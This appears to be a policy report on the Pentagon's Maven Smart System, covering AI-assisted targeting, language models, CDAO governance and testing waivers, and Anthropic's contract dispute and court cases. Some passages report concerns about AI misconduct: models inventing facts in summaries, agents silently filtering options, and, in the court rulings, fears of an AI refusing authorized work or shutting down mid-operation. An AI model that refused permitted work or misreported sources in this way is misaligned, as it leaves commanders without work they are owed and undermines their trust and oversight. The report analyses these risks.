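These feeds come in different formats. A radar reports a moving point, a ship's tracking beacon sends a name and a position, and an intelligence report may describe the same ship in a paragraph of text. Palantir joins them with a common data model, which it calls the Ontology. The model links data to the real things they describe, such as facilities and equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). If the software correctly matches all three feeds to one ship, a user who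 selects that ship can see all the data together, but a wrong match may show the user one ship with another's history.

A shared map can also make old information look current. In the invented example of the port clinic, Maven could place the 2012 outline of the naval warehouse on top of this morning's satellite image. The officer would have to notice that the two disagree and find out which is out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may do less of this checking because they assume the system has already done it.

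Maven can restrict the data users see based on their role or security clearance, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. This lets allies use the platform without seeing all US intelligence. It could also mean that the officer reviewing a target lacks access to a report that casts doubt on it.

### Finding objects in images

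Maven's image-recognition models learn from pictures in which people have labeled the objects. In a new image, a model typically marks an area, assigns it a label such as "truck" and gives a confidence score. Maven draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. An analyst who accepts the label "truck" confirms only that the object appears to be a truck, which may belong to an army or a farmer.

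The models can miss real objects or flag the wrong ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the software shows only high-confidence detections, analysts see fewer false alarms but miss more real objects. When targets are rare, most detections can be false alarms even if the model's error rates are low. Suppose 10,000 vehicles appear in a day's images and 20 of them are missile launchers. A model that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles would mark 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only about 15 percent of the flagged vehicles would be launchers.

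Analysts can rule out the 100 trucks if they have time. The two missed launchers are harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to them, and the tool is meant to save analysts from searching every image themselves.

Performance also depends on how closely the images resemble those used in training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model that must find tanks in a desert but was trained on European or winter scenes. Low-resolution images can also worsen performance. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. The confidence score is a poor safeguard because a model can give a wrong label with high confidence.

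### From a detection to an assigned weapon

Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher leaving a shelter. The table traces the launcher through Maven. It combines the functions that Stanley, CSIS and Probasco describe with the duties that US targeting doctrine assigns to people.

| Step | What the software produces | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Live video on the shared map | Choose the area to search and direct the drone |
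| 2. Detect | A box and a label on the vehicle | Check the image and accept or reject the label |
| 3. Nominate | An entry on a digital target board | Decide whether the vehicle is worth pursuing |
| 4. Validate | Intelligence on the target, with the positions of friendly forces and civilians | Establish that it is a lawful target, check the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians |
| 5. Match | A ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike | Choose an option or reject them all |
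| 6. Order | A formatted order, sent to the unit after approval | Approve the strike, if the officer holds target engagement authority |
| 7. Assess | Video of the result and a place to store damage reports | Judge what the weapon hit and whether to attack again |

In Stanley's demonstration, the user moved a detection onto the target board with three mouse clicks. Each column represented a different stage of the decision. The software then suggested weapons, and the user selected one and acted on the target without leaving the platform.

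Stanley's talk left out the fourth step, going from the detection to the choice of weapon without mentioning a no-strike list, a lawyer or an estimate of civilian harm. This is weak evidence about what commands do in practice, because a ten-minute conference talk leaves out a lot. But the demonstration doesn't show how Maven supports these checks or how long staff spend on them.

The ranking in the fifth step depends on which factors the software counts and how much weight it gives each. Suppose it scores each option from 0 to 10 for speed and for economy in fuel and ammunition. A jet scores 9 and 3, while an armed drone scores 5 and 8. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total, the jet ranks first by 7.2 to 5.9, but if it counts for 40 percent, the drone ranks first by 6.8 to 5.4. An officer who sees only the final ranking can't tell that a change in the weights would reverse it.

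According to CSIS, the Pentagon's public demonstrations compare options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Flecto also lists munitions and notes that users can change the criteria. Neither source lists expected harm to civilians as a ranking factor. Doctrine requires staff to consider that harm, and they may do so separately, but the top option on the list is the best only by the measures the software uses.

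Users need training to recognize these limits. The U.S. Army held a week-long course for future Maven trainers that ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were receiving the system so fast that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible.

### How Maven differs from an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. Some older air defenses can work this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched on that function.

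After Maven ranks the weapons, a person must still decide to attack before any unit receives an order. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can attack without another human decision.

The distinction depends on who takes the last step before an attack, not on how much of the earlier analysis a machine has done. A decision-support system could find the target, suggest its priority and recommend the weapon before an officer approves the strike. A command could also use Maven to send a target to a weapon that has its own autonomous functions, and the directive would then apply to that weapon.

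### What language models add

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and generates new text in response to a request. Maven uses such models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. When the war with Iran began, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

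Most obviously, the tools let staff ask questions in ordinary language. An officer might ask which launchers have moved since yesterday instead of filtering several databases. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe one tool for analyzing uploaded files, another for building assistants that draw on an organization's own information, and a third for creating functions without writing code. Sharing intelligence with foreign partners is notoriously slow, and Maven also has a language-model library of the rules for doing so.

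Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. He said the language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The patterns still need checking, because repeated detections beside one road may mean that launchers use it often or that drones spent more time there.

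Language models also hallucinate, which means they write fluent statements that their sources don't support. A model might invent a fact or drop an important qualification. For instance, a report might say that a building was "possibly" in military use, and a summary might list it as a military building. The reader would have to open the original report to find the mistake, which uses up some of the time the summary saved.

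Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the military generally lacks tools to detect such failures automatically or warn users when an error is more likely. They suggest narrow tasks for language models, such as preparing versions of documents that allies may read, which is a much more cautious role than interpreting an enemy's intentions.

### What commands are known to have used

Palantir's demonstrations are a poor guide to what a headquarters does each day. CSIS describes a 2023 company video in which an analyst asks an assistant about a battlefield, receives possible plans and acts on one. The video showed features that were still planned. In March 2026 Palantir gave newer examples, including an AI assistant that analyzed drone detections and recommended next steps, but a supplier's example does not show that a command used the feature in combat.

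There is strong evidence that US forces used Maven against Iran, but weaker evidence about which of its functions they used. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and the War Data Platform, which supplies data to operational users, had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

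The spokesperson did say that use reached about 20 billion tokens in one day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At 500 tokens for a short question and answer, that would be 40 million exchanges, though long documents use far more tokens. The figure shows that staff used language models heavily, but not whether they were choosing targets or summarizing supply reports.

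The Decoder summarizes news reports of more specific uses. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether strikes are legal. This use would be particularly risky because a busy officer could mistake a fluent answer for a lawyer's review.

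These reports do not establish that Claude chose the targets. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat Claude as the whole of Maven, when it is only one part. A recommendation might be based on an image-recognition model, an intelligence record, a ranking algorithm or a language model, and if it was wrong, an investigator would need to know which of these caused the error.

### Supplies, readiness and AI agents

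Some of the best-documented uses of Maven have little to do with choosing targets. When the war began, Transportation Command moved data scientists onto its operations floor, where they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One searched State Department cables for news that could affect the command's work, such as limits on flights over a country. Another summarized the past day's movements, including late ones, in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that four or five people used to do this work.

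These tools can affect a campaign too. If a summary doesn't mention that a shipment of interceptor missiles is delayed, a commander may plan to use missiles that haven't arrived.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the war also showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of its munitions. The Pentagon is adding data on supply chains, budgets and force readiness to Maven. In September, Stanley acknowledged that the department was good at short-term tactical uses but not at connecting supply data back to the manufacturers.

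Maven already holds the targets that Army units plan to attack, which should help staff predict how much ammunition those units will need. But units' reports of how much they have left are often incomplete or inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Better software would still produce bad delivery plans from inaccurate reports.

Some commands have their own tools. European Command and the CDAO built the Decision Advantage Environment, which turns Maven into a shared command-and-control system and replaces an older display of military activity. Indo-Pacific Command, now Pacific Command, has been developing the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool to help leaders weigh supplies and risks. Stanley praises both projects but gives no test results for either.

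GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial AI models, serves a much wider group than Maven. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week.

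Staff also use GenAI.mil to build AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps toward a goal with less direction than a chatbot needs. By May the portal had deployed more than 60,000 of them. Some answer questions about the law of armed conflict. An invented rule in one of those answers could do more harm than poor wording in a routine email.

Other agents are much closer to targeting. In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a project with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents. The agents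 filter the information before any person sees it, and a commander cannot tell from a short list of options what the agents left out.

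## Who controls the tools: the commands or the central offices?

A combatant command's staff may use Maven all day, but the command does not own the software, write it or certify that it is safe to run on a classified network. Central Pentagon offices and Palantir do most of that. The commands control how they set up the tools and what they do with the results. This division of work has changed several times since 2017 and was still unsettled in late 2026.

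### How Maven changed hands

Project Maven began in the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, a natural place for it since its first aim was to help intelligence analysts get through drone video. Google supplied technology at the start but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main industry partner, according to CSIS.

In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work. NGA took the geospatial side, including the image-recognition models. CDAO, which was new that year, paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text-based functions. In October 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported an official's complaint that Congress was holding up the handover.

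NGA's part became a program of record in 2023 under the name Maven, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). A program of record is an acquisition program with its own line in the Pentagon's budget and formal duties for management and testing. The Maven Smart System, the platform staff work on, did not have that status. An officer using it therefore depended on two central organizations. NGA produced the models that drew boxes around vehicles, and CDAO paid Palantir for the platform that displayed those boxes.

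The platform soon expanded beyond this arrangement. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, that at first covered Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

### The order of 9 March 2026

Nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a four-page memo with almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg moved the platform's administration and oversight from NGA to a program office in CDAO, a step CSIS says was due within 30 days. He moved its contracts to an existing Army purchasing agreement. He also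 told the under secretary for research and engineering to replace NGA as authorizing official, the person who accepts the security risk of running a system on the department's networks.

Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". Emelia Probasco, who has studied Maven's development, told DefenseScoop that it would also prompt the armed services to organize training and maintenance, which they tend not to do for a tool until it is a program of record. Maven grew quickly because it had very little formal structure, and she worried that adding more could stifle the improvements that made it popular.

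The order came during a war, so Feinberg let the research and engineering office adjust any deadline that threatened to disrupt service to users. When DefenseScoop asked all eleven commands about the change, Northern Command said it expected no disruption and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. Central Command, which was using Maven against Iran at the time, referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

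It is also unclear how much NGA gave up. The journalist Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the order, nothing would change for NGA's own Maven program, though she planned to confirm this. If she is right, NGA still builds image-recognition models for a platform it no longer administers.

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request is a better guide to its intentions. It seeks more than $2 billion for command-and-control licenses and engineering support for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau, according to FedScoop's *DOD looks to move beyond ‘fragmented’ CJADC2 deployments with $2B budget request*. More than $1.5 billion of that would widen access to Maven. That one-year request is larger than the 2025 ceiling on a Maven contract meant to last until 2029.

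### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

The transition was probably only partly completed, though the public evidence is thin. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described it as something officials had been ordered to do. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced its completion since. CDAO was clearly in charge of the platform by November, but that alone does not show that officials had finished the other tasks, such as moving the contracts and the security approval.

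By then the Pentagon had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. It made the change on 13 November, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Most of the documents that define the office's powers use the name CDAO.

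The person in charge of Maven is harder to identify. In the summer, CDAO's leadership page listed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as Maven's program director and named deputies for warfighting, intelligence and policy. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an anonymous source said in November that Solsbury no longer held the post, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did. The new website names only Stanley and his principal deputy. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". Officers in a headquarters presumably know whom to call when the software fails, but an outside investigator or a member of Congress would struggle to find the official whom Feinberg's "clear lines of accountability" lead to.

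The Pentagon also hasn't decided which office will run Maven permanently. It has tried for years to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services in one network, a goal it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In March Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to plan how to speed this up. Michael had to consider whether one manager should oversee the whole effort and report directly to the department's leaders, and whether a joint program office should take over Maven. CDAO would run the platform until Feinberg approved the plan.

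No such office seems to have opened. In May Stanley told Congress only that the department would "evaluate" centralizing this work. In August an official still told reporters that it was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Pentagon has moved faster on drones and other uncrewed systems. Hegseth created a manager of this kind for them on 29 June, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).

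Related tools remain under other offices. Since October 2025, an Air Force program office has led the Joint Fires Network, a battle-management platform meant to complement Maven, according to *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (2026), a notice from the Air Force's acquisition center, AFLCMC.

### What CDAO can order others to do

Hegseth set out many of CDAO's present powers in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued as a memo on 9 January, two months before Feinberg's order. The broadest are its powers over data. CDAO may direct the release of any of the department's data to users with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within the security rules. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. Hegseth also gave the services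 and other parts of the department 30 days to send catalogs of their data to CDAO.

In the invented case of the port clinic, if the list of medical sites is in a database that targeting staff cannot open, CDAO can get them access. But wider access would not update old records. CDAO could share the 2012 warehouse file with every headquarters without anyone checking whether the navy still uses both buildings.

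Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Each has one accountable leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary and the under secretary every month. Each project was due to have a first demonstration by users within six months. Every combatant command had to name at least three projects of its own to follow these, and CDAO ranks that larger group by speed and impact.

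Hegseth told CDAO to track how fast the projects deploy tools, how much people use AI systems and what effect they have on missions. He wrote that the department would base future funding mainly on the measures of use and effect. He did not ask for a count of false detections, rejected recommendations or civilians harmed. "Mission impact" could include all of these, but a project leader who needs next year's money will find it easier to show that a tool was deployed quickly and is widely used.

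Commanders have their own reasons to cooperate with the central offices. Each had to appoint an officer to work with CDAO on integrating AI into the command. A commander who doubts a tool can still tell staff not to use it, but military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a budget review.

### Can the department waive its testing rules?

The memo created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority "to waive non-statutory requirements". In the same paragraph, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate. He makes no exception for tests of software used in targeting. As worded, the memo lets the board waive testing rules the department wrote for itself, but not those Congress wrote into law.

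Hegseth's public remarks support this reading. In a January speech, he said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived a test for Maven.

Some important rules can be waived. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy officer (Courtney 2026), explains that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires the government to test a model on data that the contractor did not use to train it. Without that rule, a supplier could test a model on the same images it was trained on, and the model would score well even if it failed on new ones. The rule comes from a department manual rather than a statute.

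The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a team from across the department to develop a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The board cannot cancel that requirement. But Congress left the department to write the standards, so the board could arguably waive one in a particular case.

Pressure for waivers is likely because Hegseth's January memo also calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. According to Courtney, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a service's network routinely takes three to six months. Defense One reported in September that Stanley called these approvals a real bottleneck and said his office was trying out AI to speed them up. Until that works, officials will have to miss the 30-day target, approve models with less scrutiny or ask the board for help.

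Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a reasonable argument in a war, when an old model may miss a launcher that a new one would find. It is a weaker argument for skipping tests, because without a test nobody knows whether the new model finds more launchers. Feinberg's promise of rigorous testing for Maven conflicts with the January memo, and neither document explains which should take priority when a test would delay an update.

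### One under secretary over most of it

Until 2025 the head of CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon then assigned the office to the under secretary for research and engineering, and some analysts warned that this could bury its work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official, argued that the move had let the office work much faster. At the time, a defense official told MeriTalk that the change would add no layers of review and that CDAO would keep its duties under the law.

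CDAO has since gained powers and money, so the fear that it would be sidelined looks mistaken so far. Michael oversees the office that deploys Maven, hears appeals over data and runs the board that can waive requirements. Under Feinberg's order he is also responsible for accepting the platform's security risk. This clearly helps accountability, since Congress can put many of its questions to one person. The problem now is that Hegseth has told Michael to speed up the tools, and Michael also decides how much risk is acceptable.

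Outside Michael's office, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation issues the manual on AI testing, and each service has its own test authority. Courtney points out that these authorities decide for themselves how much evidence is enough and need not accept one another's results. A combatant command could therefore use AI tools that have passed quite different tests.

### Who decides what

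The table draws on the two memos, the law and military doctrine. Some entries describe arrangements that Feinberg ordered but that may not yet be complete.

| Matter | Who mainly decides | What the combatant commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Congress, at the request of the Pentagon's leaders | State what the command needs |
| Models | CDAO for language models; NGA for at least some image-recognition models | Report errors and restrict a model's use |
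| Data | The agencies that keep the records; CDAO can order them to share | Supply local data and report outdated records |
| Security approval | The under secretary for research and engineering | Set stricter rules for the command's own staff |
| Testing | The Pentagon's test director sets policy; program offices and test agencies carry it out; the waiver board can lift rules that are not in law | Try tools in exercises before relying on them |
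| Software updates | CDAO's Maven office and Palantir | Ask for changes and report faults |
| Local settings | The command's staff | Choose displays, steps of work and ranking criteria |
| Training | The services and the Maven program office | Require more training before staff use a function |
| Rules of engagement | The President and the Secretary of Defense | Propose rules and add restrictions |
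| The strike itself | The officer with target engagement authority | Approve, refuse or delegate, within limits from above |

The January memo does not mention rules of engagement or give CDAO any say in approving a strike, so the formal power to attack stays in the chain of command from the President to the commander. Most decisions about the software used to prepare the attack are made outside that chain.

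Suppose a command's staff have used one language model for months to summarize intelligence reports. They have learned which mistakes it tends to make and when to check the original report. Then CDAO replaces the model with a newer one. The new model may be better on average, but it will make different mistakes, and the staff don't yet know what they are.

A command's AI tools could easily change during a campaign. Harper reported that the strikes on Iran that Stanley credits to Maven took 38 days. If CDAO met its 30-day target, a model released on the first day of such a campaign would reach the staff before the campaign ended. The supplier could just as easily update the platform during that time. Stanley said in September that the department prefers to license software instead of owning it, so that the supplier can keep changing it during the license period. The January memo does not give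 a commander the right to delay an update or to be told how the new version performed in tests.

The commander still answers for the decision to strike. The people who selected the model, accepted its risks and changed it do not report to the commander, and the commander cannot discipline them. They answer to officials in Washington, and the two lines of authority meet only near the top, in the office of the Secretary of Defense. A commander who thinks an update is dangerous can stop staff from using it but has to persuade someone in Washington to fix it. (Whether any of these people could be legally liable for a wrongful strike is a separate matter.)

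### The case for central control

A ship that sails from the Persian Gulf past the southern tip of India leaves Central Command's region and enters Pacific Command's. If the two headquarters use different software that doesn't follow common standards, someone may have to re-enter the ship's history by hand and could make mistakes.

Commands left to themselves have tended to build separate systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says* quotes a speaker complaining that "each theater is implementing its own flavor" of joint command and control. Her example was Indo-Pacific Command, which built its own chain of sensors and weapons for finding and attacking targets, and its own secure network for sharing information. She also blamed the Pentagon, saying the commands had built their own tools because it had not delivered one for everybody.

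The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about the central offices in April 2025. According to CSIS's summary of its report, the Pentagon had no framework to guide its work on joint command and control and had not set specific goals for tracking progress. The auditors also found that the military departments duplicated one another's work, that restrictive rules kept them from sharing data, and that they knew too little about what others had learned from experiments.

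Feinberg's order and CDAO's new powers deal with some of these problems. One office now administers the main platform and can override many refusals to share data. There is less sign that the missing goals have been set. When DefenseScoop asked in August how far the commands had integrated their systems, and whether every command could get the latest technology through Maven, a Pentagon official did not answer directly.

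Central control should also make it easier to correct errors, because one repair can reach every command. But a bad update to a shared model could mislead eleven headquarters at once, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation. A single platform also makes the Pentagon more dependent on its supplier. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the one platform for command and control would lock in Palantir for a decade. Hegseth's January memo requires new AI systems to have replaceable parts that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. This would reduce the dependence if program managers enforce it.

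### The case for control by the commands

Much of the information a tool needs is specific to a region. In his testimony, Stanley described plans for regional computing centers, where staff could adapt models to the military equipment found in the Pacific or to the dialects in communications intercepted by Central Command. An engineer in Washington can do the technical work of adapting a model, but analysts who have watched a region for years are more likely to notice that the model labels a common fishing boat as a patrol craft.

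Commands can also move quickly. Transportation Command's data scientists built their own apps without waiting for a central program to set requirements. Stanley blames the Pentagon's older programs of record for keeping users at a distance and delivering tools that were already obsolete or solved the wrong problem. He credits Maven's success to engineers who sat with the people doing the work. His argument is close to Probasco's worry, and it is awkward for him because he has to turn Maven into a program of record.

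Central offices can also respond quickly, however. Stanley says that his Maven team met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the war. A central office can respond that fast when one command is fighting and has everyone's attention, but it would be harder if two commands were at war at once and wanted different things.

Some projects are meant to combine the two approaches. CDAO and European Command developed a registry for coordinating weapons, training and supplies for Ukraine, and a shared workspace where the United States, NATO and the European Union manage that aid. They also worked together on the Decision Advantage Environment and are now working on AI agents for the command's headquarters. Indo-Pacific Command co-leads Agent Network and another of Hegseth's seven projects, while CDAO provides money and technical help for the command's own supply-planning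 tool.

This is probably the most sensible way to divide the work. The command knows the problem and has the local data, while the central office can pay for engineers and keep the tool compatible with what others use. But joint development makes it less clear who is responsible for testing a tool and noticing when it stops working well. That may not matter much for software that tracks training courses, but Agent Network is meant to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, so somebody should settle who is responsible before a command depends on it.

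### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of the platform, MSS NATO, in March 2025. The alliance's communications and information agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that directs NATO's military operations, and said the process took only six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. Like the US, NATO has a central agency that buys software for commanders, but this purchase was for one operational command instead of eleven.

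One officer works under both arrangements, because the American who leads European Command is, by long custom, also NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. That officer's two staffs use versions of the same Palantir product, which two organizations bought under separate contracts. If the two versions gave conflicting results about a target, the commander would have to raise the problem with CDAO in Washington for the US version and with NATO's agency for the NATO version.

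## Can the companies that supply the AI limit how commands use it?

A supplier can write limits into its contract, but it may have no way to enforce them once its model runs on a classified network. The Pentagon can also refuse to buy on those terms. In 2026 a dispute over contract terms between officials in Washington and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, forced every command that used Claude through Maven to change its language model. The commands were not parties to the contract.

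### From contract to ban

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards at the same time, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

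Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in those terms, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

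In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's January AI strategy then extended the demand to other suppliers by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits to Under Secretary Emil Michael by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to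 agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

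The war with Iran began a day later. US forces used Claude with Maven to plan thousands of strikes despite the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, but the next day Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

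### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
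| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Later steps | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of an operation. Lin found in the order that it could not. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter or shut it down. To update Claude, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

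The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it. Lin found no basis for expecting this. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public.

The appeals court accepted that the department, in Judge Gregory Katsas's words, "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Katsas also cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

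The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence of bad intent the government needs. Testing would probably catch a model that refused a whole category of military work, but it could miss a rare refusal. That risk exists with every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's reasoning is more convincing on this point, because the government's only remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it distrusted the company. But judges usually give officials a lot of discretion on national security, especially during a war.

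The rulings can coexist. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks the broader punishments, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since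 2018.

### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the change had not affected operations, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

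Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael did not identify the versions or explain which model does which job. He said that users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. These opinions don't show whether the new models make fewer mistakes when summarizing intelligence reports, and both Michael and Sankar had an interest in describing the change as a success.

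CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. The full contracts do not appear to be public. Hegseth's strategy implies that they contain the "any lawful use" clause, but a supplier might still have kept some control by technical means. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

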